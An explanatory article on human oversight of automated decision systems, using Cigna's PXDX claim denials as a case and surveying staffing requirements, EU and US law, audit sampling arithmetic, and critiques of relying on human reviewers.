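# Human supervision of automated decision systems: staffing, incentives and accountability in the companies that use them

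## What it means to supervise an automated decision system

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person, a transaction or an action. Companies use such systems to settle insurance claims, sort job applications, take down posts, steer cars and change computer code. Human oversight is the work of monitoring such a system and intervening to prevent or correct harm. The people who do this work are supervisors, whether they check individual decisions, watch the totals or audit the results a year later. A supervisor who checks individual decisions is a reviewer, and a reviewer who reverses or changes a system's decision overrides it.

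Health insurance is a good example because the software is common there and decisions are documented. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the American health policy research organisation KFF, cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states. In it, 84% reported using AI or machine learning, for tasks that include prior authorisation (the insurer's decision, before treatment, on whether to cover it). Many insurers also pledged in 2025 that medical professionals would review prior authorisation denials made on clinical grounds. How much this review protects patients depends on what the professionals see and have time to do.

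### One claim, from submission to appeal

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, the insurer that managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reconstructed the case in March 2023 from internal documents and interviews with former Cigna staff. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The software is a simple matching system more than a decade old, so the stages of the decision are easy to tell apart.

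By setting the rules, people at Cigna decided many claims before anyone had filed them. A team drew up a list, called PXDX (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which the company would pay for each. In 2014 officials considered adding a nerve test that Cigna had until then paid for without review. They estimated that with this change Cigna would deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. They acknowledged that it would "create a negative customer experience", and added the test.

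When van Terheyden's claim came in, the software compared his diagnosis with the list, found a mismatch and flagged the claim for denial. The claim then went for approval to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who could have stopped that individual denial. The director who signed van Terheyden's denial letter denied about 60,000 claims in a single month, according to records ProPublica reviewed. Across the company, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total. Former employees said the directors saw no patient records. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them, and declined to elaborate.

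A supervisor can also monitor decisions as the system makes them and stop the system when, for instance, denials of one test suddenly jump. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared, but this count measured their speed and would not have shown whether the denials were correct.

To find out how many decisions are wrong, someone has to take a sample of closed claims, open the files and decide each one again. This is an audit, an examination of results and controls after the fact. It comes too late to help the patients unless the company reopens their claims, but unlike an appeals process, an audit of a random sample can give an error rate for the whole system.

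The appeal is the last chance to act. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial of van Terheyden's claim because his records didn't already show a deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. He then went to an external review. Seven months after the test, a doctor outside Cigna found that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

Few denials reach a person through appeals, because few patients file them. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), insurers on the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024. Patients appealed some 263,000 of them, or about 0.3%, and the insurers upheld roughly two thirds of the denials they reconsidered. These figures are weak evidence of how often software errs, because only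 5% of the reasons insurers gave for denials concerned medical necessity and the data do not separate automated decisions from others.

Appeals against prior authorisation denials succeed more often. In 2025, large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage (private plans for people on Medicare), 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% on the marketplace, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). In Medicare Advantage, an upheld denial goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The federal health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives plans a reason to look harder the first time. Even there, only 11.5% of denials were appealed in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. The overturn rates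 shouldn't be applied to denials that nobody appealed, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed only because a missing document turns up.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is "in the loop" when a decision cannot take effect until that person approves it. A person is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can interrupt it. Cigna's medical directors were in the loop for denials, because each denial needed a signature. Cigna said that PXDX automatically approved claims that arrived with the correct diagnosis codes, so no doctor had to approve those payments. A manager who watched those payments and could suspend them would be on the loop.

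Both terms describe a person's position in the process but don't specify what the person does there. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. A doctor working at that rate is as much in the loop as one who spends twenty minutes on each file. A supervisor on the loop with a good alarm and a working stop button might well prevent more harm than either doctor.

The terms also leave out much of the claim's history. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader division from earlier research, into oversight at design time, run time and inspection time. Writing the PXDX list belongs to design time, signing denials and watching the stream to run time, and audits to inspection time. In the paper's workshops, domain experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an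 answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's weak spots or concentrating on borderline cases. These findings describe how the work felt to a few small groups, so they do not establish which method catches more errors.

### Layers of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer the fullest recent framework. They treat oversight as something an organisation has to set up on purpose, by giving named people the task and training them for it, and they judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. They separate the task (a radiologist reading a scan with an AI tool, say) from the oversight of that task, which they divide into at least three layers:

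- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs. The supervisor halts, changes or overrides one before it does harm.
- **Systemic oversight** looks at results in bulk, often over days or weeks, and leads to changes in the system or in the work around it, such as retraining a model whose accuracy has drifted.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces regulations and contracts. In a hospital, a compliance officer might use patient reports to insist on retraining.

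In the Cigna case, the medical director's signature was real-time oversight. Systemic oversight would have meant checking whether outside reviewers kept reversing vitamin D denials and, if so, correcting the list. A compliance officer would have asked whether the company was keeping its promises to plan members. Patients who sued Cigna in 2023 say it was not, because the plans reserved decisions on medical necessity for a medical director. Mondaq, a legal news service, reports that the court read the plan terms the same way in 2025, when it refused to dismiss that part of the case. The ruling allowed the claim to go forward but did not decide the facts.

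The layers depend on one another. The external reviewer's decision got one bill paid, but it could help the next patient only if someone reported it to the people who maintained the list.

Within every layer, Gaube and colleagues distinguish monitoring from intervening. Monitoring means observing what the system does and comparing it with a standard, such as an accuracy threshold or a legal rule. Supervisors must receive the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervening means acting on what they find, by correcting an output, stopping the process or passing the case to someone else. To do this, supervisors need authority, skill and willingness, as well as an action that is available in time and has acceptable drawbacks. Supervision is a cycle in which they monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene and then monitor the effect.

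If the former employees are right, Cigna's medical directors could intervene by withholding a signature, but they could hardly monitor the decisions because they could not tell a sound denial from a bad one without the patient's file. A company can therefore give its reviewers full authority to override decisions and still get almost no overrides.

The framework is a way of describing oversight, and its developers have tried it on four cases: hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. This is some evidence that the exercise is useful, but it is not yet evidence that organisations catch more errors after going through it.

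### Who runs the system, and what kind of system it is

The deployer is the organisation that uses a system in its own work, and the developer is the organisation that built it. Cigna was both, but they are often different companies. KFF, for example, describes technology firms competing to sell claims software to insurers. The separation affects supervision because the deployer hires the reviewers, while the developer may be the only one able to change the model. Employers are also involved, because most American workers with job-based insurance belong to plans that their employer funds itself. Under federal law, the employer is expected to monitor the companies it pays to run the plan.

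Systems also differ in how much they leave to people. In decision support, the software offers a score, a flag or a draft and a person decides, while in full automation the output takes effect by itself. Cigna's approvals were fully automated. Its denials were nominally decision support, but that description is hard to defend when each took 1.2 seconds. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation with too little checking, can turn decision support into full automation in practice, even if the software stays the same. A 2023 class action against UnitedHealthcare makes a related claim, alleging that the company overrode the judgement of treating physicians on the basis of an AI model, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). A federal court let the plaintiffs' contract claims proceed in February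 2025.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and acts through tools such as files, code or payments. A hypothetical claims agent requests records from the clinic, reads them, compares them with the policy, writes to the patient and releases the money. A reviewer who approves only the final letter may never learn that the agent requested the wrong records at the start, but approving every step means handling five requests instead of one. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several agents interact, and that such systems may need limits built in before deployment.

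### Accountability and the accountability gap

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Under this definition, anyone who calls Cigna accountable has to say to whom, for what, and what happens if its explanation is poor.

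The bodies that have examined PXDX have different powers. The external reviewer could judge van Terheyden's denial but had no power over the list. A committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents on the whole practice in May 2023, as ProPublica reported, but that request could not reverse any denials. A court can order a remedy if the patient can show that the software handled the claim, which is difficult because patients cannot see the process. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge held that three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge the use of PXDX. A Cigna medical officer had declared that every PXDX denial produces a separate letter and that these three had no such letters on file. The plaintiffs argued that Cigna routinely hid its use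 of the system, but they offered no evidence. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes the same obstacle in other suits.

Bovens's relation also assumes that the actor could have behaved differently. If the duty to answer falls on someone who could not have prevented the harm, the forum gets an explanation from the wrong person and the harm is likely to recur. An accountability gap exists when no one had both the power to prevent a harm and the duty to answer for it. According to Cigna's former employees, the director whose name was on the letter lacked the information to catch the mistake, while the people who could have changed the list signed no letters. Gaube and colleagues warn of this pattern, in which overseers carry responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Cigna as a company, however, had the power to change the process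 and owed duties to its members, so there is no gap if a forum can hold the company to account as well as the employee. The philosopher Andreas Matthias's "responsibility gap" (2004) is a separate problem, which arises when a machine learns from experience and behaves in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. An accountability gap can occur even when a system follows a fixed list of rules.

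### What people disagree about

People who agree that van Terheyden's denial was a mistake may still disagree about the remedy. One option is to require enough qualified reviewers, with enough time to open each file. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach by requiring people to oversee high-risk systems. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the PXDX list, objected that reviewing every rejection by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors and make medicine more expensive.

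Sceptics doubt that the extra doctors would help much. A doctor with more time may still defer to the software, and the signature then gives the decision unearned credibility. Rather than rely on reviewers as the safeguard, these sceptics would have companies prove that a system is fit for the job or do without it. Others would hand most of the checking to an automated monitor, software that examines another system's decisions and flags some of them. Only the flagged cases would then go to people, a step known as escalation, so any error that the monitor missed would go through.

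Each of these arrangements lets some errors through, and someone has to pay for them. Van Terheyden faced a $350 bill and spent months on appeals. If he had given up, he would have paid the whole bill and Cigna would have saved the money. Some argue that the deployer should pay for wrong decisions whether or not anyone appeals, which would give it a reason to look for them. Someone would also have to review the uncontested denials to find the wrong ones.

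## The case for requiring enough qualified reviewers

The most direct way to make sure someone finds the wrong denials that nobody appeals is to require companies to employ people for the work. EU legislators, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), trade unions and medical associations have each pressed for some version of this. They argue that oversight fails when a company adds it to the duties of staff who are already busy. For example, a hiring manager gets a dashboard of scores on top of her usual work, or a doctor gets a queue of flagged claims and a monthly count of how many he has cleared. If these reviewers approve wrong decisions, supporters of a requirement blame the working conditions and want the law to change them.

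Some supporters also have a reason that would hold even if algorithms made fewer mistakes than managers do. In a press release from Senator McNerney's office, Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said that workplaces cannot have AI firing people or algorithms disciplining them. Doctors' organisations emphasise expertise more. In June 2023, three months after ProPublica's report on Cigna, the American Medical Association called on insurers that use AI in prior authorisation to include review by clinicians who know the service in question and have no incentive to deny care.

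### What the job requires

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access (the relevant knowledge), self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the supervisor can change the outcome. A person who may only watch has none, nor does one who has only "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or objections that the organisation routinely disregards. The power needed depends on the system. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its output and report problems to the provider. The employer has to provide an override that works before the harm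 occurs and give the supervisor enough time to use it.

Epistemic access requires the supervisor to know enough about the case, the system and the possible remedies to choose well. The employer therefore has to hire people who understand the field, give them the case file and train them. The training should preferably use the system's own mistakes, because practice with known errors can help people recognise them later. The order in which supervisors see information also matters, because a judge who has already seen a defendant's high risk score tends to notice the facts that fit it. Making people think about a case before they see the score seems to reduce this effect somewhat, though they like the system less.

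Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, and a tired or bored person can lose it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Telling that person to concentrate won't help much, so the employer has to change the workload or make the work more varied.

Fitting intentions are the hardest for an employer to arrange, since the supervisor must want to reduce the risk. A human resources manager who must both guard against unfairness and invite only the best candidates may find that the two duties conflict. If reviewers must file a report only when they override the software, some will also agree with it just to avoid the report. An employer could remove that incentive by asking reviewers for reasons whether they agree or override. Faas and colleagues add that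 more satisfying work may make good intentions more likely, though it cannot stop someone who means harm.

On this account, people with causal power, knowledge and self-control are morally responsible for the outcome. An employer who withholds any of these from a reviewer cannot fairly blame the reviewer. By that standard, if Cigna's former employees are right, the people who designed the process deserve most of the blame for a bad PXDX denial.

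This is a conceptual argument, and Sterz and colleagues say that establishing which working conditions matter in particular cases will take considerable research. They also leave open how much effectiveness is enough. That makes the theory hard to disprove, because after any failure a supporter can say that a condition must have been missing. To test it, someone would have to specify the time, training and authority in advance and then count the errors that reviewers catch.

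### What the law requires, and from when

Legislators have written parts of this view into law, but some of the most important duties have not yet taken effect. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

| Rule | What people must do | Applies from | Number of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Oversee high-risk systems, with competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Two people to confirm a remote biometric identification, otherwise none |
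| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Intervene on request where the law allows a solely automated decision | 25 May 2018 | None |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Intervene on request after a significant, solely automated decision | 5 February 2026 | None |
| EU Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Oversee automated decisions about platform workers, decide on suspensions and dismissals, answer requests for review | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | "Sufficient", no figure |
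| California SB 1120 | Decide whether care is medically necessary | 1 January 2025 | None |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Review each medical-necessity denial individually | 1 July 2026 | None |
| California SB 947 | Corroborate a dismissal or disciplinary decision that rests primarily on software | 1 July 2027 | None |

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between developer and deployer. Under Article 14, the developer must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to suitable people. High-risk uses include sorting job applicants and scoring credit. The duties for these uses were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into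 force in July postponed them by 16 months.

Sterz and colleagues compared the near-final text of the Act with their conditions and found that it covers causal power, knowledge and self-control, but includes little about intentions beyond the deterrent effect of penalties. They also point out that Article 14 lists the ability to interpret a system's output but does not mention its input. This omission would matter in a case like PXDX, where the output was easy to interpret but, according to the former employees, reviewers did not see the patient's file.

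Only the AI Act specifies a number of reviewers. When a system uses biometric data, such as an image of a face, to identify someone at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can make exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. Even this rule does not limit how many identifications the same two people may handle in a day.

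#### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

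A company might try to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding an employee who approves everything. Regulators had already ruled this out when Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarised their advice that reviewers must check the system's recommendation and not apply it routinely.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a related problem, in which one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a poor score for a loan applicant, who then did not get the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the applicant would have no recourse, because the lender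 could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would have no duty to.

SCHUFA supports the view that a decision is still automated if the person at the end of the process mostly follows the score. But the court did not say how long or how carefully someone must look at a case before the decision stops being automated.

The UK has since relaxed its version of the rule. According to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, companies may now automate significant decisions in more circumstances, except where they process specially protected data, such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision, let them give their views and contest it, and have a person intervene on request. These safeguards do not apply if the decision already had "meaningful human involvement". An employer can therefore either have people properly consider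 every candidate or let the software decide and keep people available for those who object.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers the ICO engaged with thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, while the evidence indicated that the tools were making them. In one case study, software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. It says human involvement must cover every candidate, not just those with high scores. Configuring the model doesn't count as involvement either, because people did that long before anyone decided about a particular applicant. By the same reasoning, the team that wrote Cigna's PXDX list could not count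 as the reviewers of van Terheyden's claim.

The ICO's *Human review* guidance is more specific about working conditions than most of the legislation. It tells organisations to give reviewers a "manageable caseload" and enough resources to spend appropriate time on their tasks. Reviewers should have suitable qualifications and training, and enough independence to influence senior management, with reporting lines that reflect this. Organisations should log overrides and the reasons for them. They can also run mystery-shopping exercises, using deliberately misleading information, to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. The guidance sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case.

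Some of these expectations may still change. The ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions in March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. The ICO became the Information Commission on 30 September, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) records. In November, its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

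#### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, comes closest to a staffing rule. Article 10 requires governments to make platforms provide "sufficient human resources" to oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects. These reviewers must have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. This protection helps them judge decisions honestly, because a reviewer who fears for her job has a reason to agree with the system. Only a human may suspend or terminate a worker's account. Article 11 lets a worker request a review of a serious decision and receive a reasoned written reply within two weeks.

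Only four of the 27 member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, met the directive's deadline of 2 December 2026, according to findings by the news site EUobserver cited in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) and Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) had counted three, without Lithuania, and eight states, including Germany, that had not even published a draft. 444 reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had complied with parts of the directive.

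A directive binds governments, so in most EU countries couriers generally cannot yet hold a platform to the staffing duty, although the GDPR applies in all of them. Silvia Rainone, a senior researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, told EUobserver that the delays were not especially dramatic in countries with recent or approaching elections. According to Europinione, she was more worried that the Czech government might use the new law to weaken protections for workers in other sectors. In its manual for national negotiators, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) describes the directive's core elements as "not up for renegotiation" and warns against turning them into rights that exist only on paper. The duty to provide "sufficient" staff could easily become meaningless if national laws repeat the word without explaining it.

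#### Insurance denials and dismissals in the United States

California's SB 1120, which the California Medical Association sponsored, applies to insurers that use software to review requests for care. It allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to decide that care is not medically necessary. The software must consider the patient's own clinical history and cannot rely solely on group data. Arizona's HB 2175 requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and to exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

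A doctor could hardly comply with either law by signing batches of denials without opening a file, as Cigna's former employees described. But neither law sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per doctor. Both also leave out many patients, because federal law largely exempts employers' self-funded health plans from state insurance rules. In 2026 California extended the same principle to treatment. According to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*, AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

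Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, from July 2027 employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the result. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

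However, SB 947 allows the reviewer to corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a faulty door sensor records an employee as absent, a manager who rereads the sensor data will repeat the mistake. Personnel files and witness interviews would be more likely to reveal the error, but the law only allows them as evidence and doesn't require the employer to consult them. The law also doesn't define "primarily", so an employer could claim that the software was only one factor.

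The law is narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Unions can also give up the protection by explicitly waiving it in a collective agreement, as CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows.

#### Why the rules contain so few numbers

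Sterz and colleagues consider some vagueness essential to their definition, because the knowledge or power that is enough in one setting may be too little in another. The same argument applies to staffing. One reviewer per thousand decisions might be more than enough for parking permits but dangerously few for cancer treatment. But words such as "sufficient" and "manageable" let a company decide for itself how many people to employ until a regulator or court disagrees. Instead of setting a universal ratio, a regulator could ask each company to state how many decisions it makes, how long a proper review takes and how many hours its reviewers have. None of the seven rules in the table requires companies to publish this calculation, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the staff could do the work.

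### The objection that nobody can read everything

Many systems make more decisions than any plausible staff could examine. Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials over two months. If a proper review took 20 minutes (an invented figure), the same denials would need 100,000 hours, or more than 300 doctors each spending 150 hours a month on reviews. Alan Muney's complaint that such reviews would make medicine more expensive is hard to dismiss at that scale. A large insurer could still pay for them, but proper review may be close to impossible for a service that makes millions of decisions a day.

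A common reply is that nobody needs to read everything, because a random sample can reveal whether a system makes mistakes. Let p be the share of decisions that are wrong and n the number of cases in the sample. The chance that a single case is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are correct is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of meeting at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

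For a sample of n cases to have at least a 95% chance of including an error, n must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), where p is the error rate and ln is the natural logarithm. That means 299 cases at an error rate of 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%. Dividing three by the error rate approximates this minimum.

The sample size hardly depends on how many decisions the company makes, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. An insurer with a million denials needs about the same 299 cases as one with 50,000. If reviewers find no errors in those 299, the company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. A large company needs only one person for a few weeks to review that many cases, so sampling appeals even to people who want more human review. The ICO expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size and the error rate they will tolerate.

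The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they miss half of them, the company needs to review 598 cases at a 1% error rate and 5,990 at 0.1%. The calculation also assumes a random sample. A company that samples from appeals, or from cases in which the software was unsure, will learn about those cases and not about the system as a whole.

A company also needs to review more cases to measure how common errors are than to find one error. If it finds one in 299 cases, it knows only that the true rate is probably between 0.01% and nearly 2%. To estimate a true rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point, it needs roughly 1,500 cases.

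Errors that cluster in a small group are easy to miss. In an invented example, one type of blood test makes up 1% of all claims, and the software wrongly denies 10% of those but makes no other mistakes. The overall error rate is 0.1%, so a random sample of all claims needs 2,995 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one error. A sample of only claims for that test needs 29. But someone has to suspect the test first, which takes the kind of knowledge qualified reviewers have, so expertise matters more when a company uses sampling to reduce the number of reviewers it needs.

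### What sampling cannot do for the person wrongly refused

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company refuses 100,000 applications in a month and that 1% of the refusals, or 1,000, are wrong. A random sample of 299 refusals will contain about three of the wrong ones, which reviewers can correct. The other 997 people don't benefit unless the company uses the sample to find them, and they have no way of knowing that the review took place.

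The UK rules treat human review as a matter of individual rights. Under the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), spot checks do not satisfy the right to human intervention, because the affected person must be the one who requests the review. A suitably qualified reviewer must then look at the data the system used and anything the person adds, and have the authority to change the decision. The company has one month to act on the request, or up to three in complex cases.

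Review on request helps only those who ask. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal. If the same share of the 100,000 people ask for a review, the company must review 5,000 cases. At 20 minutes a case, this takes about 11 full-time reviewers, and the sample of 299 adds less than one. Reading every refusal would take about 222. The smaller team would correct around 53 of the 1,000 wrong refusals, assuming that people with good cases are no more likely to ask than anyone else. The true number would probably be higher, but most of the 1,000 would still go uncorrected.

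A company can help more wrongly refused applicants by using each confirmed error to find others. If the three errors in the sample all involve the same faulty rule, staff can search for every other refusal that the rule produced and reopen those cases. The ICO's draft partly supports this approach by telling companies to monitor the outcomes of human reviews, since frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. Under the Platform Work Directive, a platform that finds decisions that infringed workers' rights must take steps to avoid such decisions in future. Correcting the system protects only future applicants, so companies also need staff with the time and authority to reopen past refusals.

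## The case against relying on human reviewers

All of this assumes that a reviewer with enough time, training and authority will usually recognise a wrong decision. Ben Green (2021) thinks legislators have taken that for granted. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government software and concluded that they protect people badly. He also thinks they can do harm by making faulty software look safe enough to use.

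### Why Green thinks the policies fail

The policies take three approaches. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Some stress discretion: officials may use the software but must remain free to depart from it. Others require "meaningful" human input.

When a rule prohibits solely automated decisions, agencies are tempted to add a routine sign-off. A rule that gives employees discretion lets them disagree with the software but doesn't help them know when they should. Rules that require meaningful input are more demanding, but Green objects that they still depend on people being able to tell when the software is wrong, an ability the evidence suggests they lack. People often defer to software when it is wrong, and some of their overrides replace a correct output with a mistake.

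Those unnecessary overrides matter more than one might expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 of the 50 but also reverses 30 decisions that were right. There are now 60 wrong decisions, so the review has made things worse, although the reviewer caught 40% of the errors and wrongly reversed only about 3% of the correct decisions. In general, if e is the software's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer corrects and f the share of correct decisions the reviewer spoils, review reduces the number of errors only if:

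c × e > f × (1 − e)

If the software is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches 40% of those errors, the reviewer reduces the total number of errors only by wrongly overturning fewer than about 2.1% of the software's correct decisions. If the software improves until it is wrong in 1% of cases, that limit falls to about 0.4%. A reviewer who improves a mediocre system can therefore make a good one worse. This calculation counts all errors equally, which is often wrong. If an insurer's doctors can only turn denials into approvals, the insurer risks paying for some unnecessary tests, and many people would accept that in exchange for fewer wrongly denied patients.

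If reviewers can't do what a policy expects of them, Green argues, the policy gives officials and the public a false sense of security. An agency can then adopt software that it would otherwise have had to defend on its merits. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, partly because they remained free to disagree with it. If judges seldom recognise a bad score, that freedom is a poor reason to allow the scores. Requiring human review also lets the agency and the software's vendor avoid responsibility by saying that a person made the decision.

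Green's survey shows what policies require, while his claim about human ability rests on separate research, discussed in a later section. Governments have kept adopting such policies. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI.

### Evidence before deployment

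Green proposes making institutions, rather than individual reviewers, the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and support any human oversight it proposes with empirical evidence. The public would then have a chance to review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

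Under most of the rules in the previous section, a company or agency may use a system once it has assigned someone to oversee it, and critics have to show afterwards that the oversight failed. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show that the oversight works before using the system.

A hypothetical insurer could test its review process on 500 closed claims that independent specialists have already decided. It would compare the error rates of its software alone, its doctors alone, and its doctors using the software. If doctors with the software did no better than the software alone, the insurer couldn't present them as protection against the software's mistakes. It would have to redesign the review and test it again, show that the software was good enough without the doctors, or not use the software.

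Trials of human reviewers tend to overstate how well they catch errors. People pay more attention when they know they are being tested, and a trial usually contains more errors than ordinary work so that there is something to measure. In real use, errors may be rare, and a reviewer may have seen hundreds of correct decisions that day. A company would therefore have to keep testing its reviewers after deployment.

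A strict version of Green's rule could also block software that is better than what it would replace. Clerks and doctors make mistakes without any software, and nobody required them to prove their accuracy before they started. A fair test would compare the new arrangement with the old one as well as with an ideal.

### Does the argument apply to companies?

Green wrote about governments, but his claim about human ability applies to anyone who reviews software's decisions, including a doctor who reviews claims for a private insurer. According to the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025), he also explained in the *Financial Times* why human oversight of commercial algorithms such as Gmail's spam filter doesn't always work. One of his reasons is that the overseers have many cases and a tight schedule.

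The claim about false security also applies here. The Tech Policy Press commentary *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that companies can avoid the GDPR's protections by setting up a review department, without seriously considering whether to use the technology. This oversimplifies the law, since regulators don't accept routine approval as human involvement. But until a regulator finds out that the approval is routine, the company benefits from appearing to have people in charge.

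Democratic approval is harder to transfer to companies. A city council can vote on whether the police may use a risk score, but a company has no electorate. Its shareholders can vote, but they aren't the people whose claims it denies. A regulator could approve high-risk systems before companies use them, or a works council could approve software that manages staff. Either would give people outside management some say, though neither represents the public as an elected body does.

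Green's demand for evidence makes most sense for companies whose errors can seriously harm people who can't easily go elsewhere. Job applicants don't choose the employer's software, and some patients have an insurer their employer chose. Approval seems less necessary for a spam filter, where a mistake usually does little harm and people can change their email provider.

### The moral crumple zone

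*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person who had limited control over an automated system can be blamed when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish compares this to a human operator who takes the blame and so protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it. This may be deliberate or accidental.

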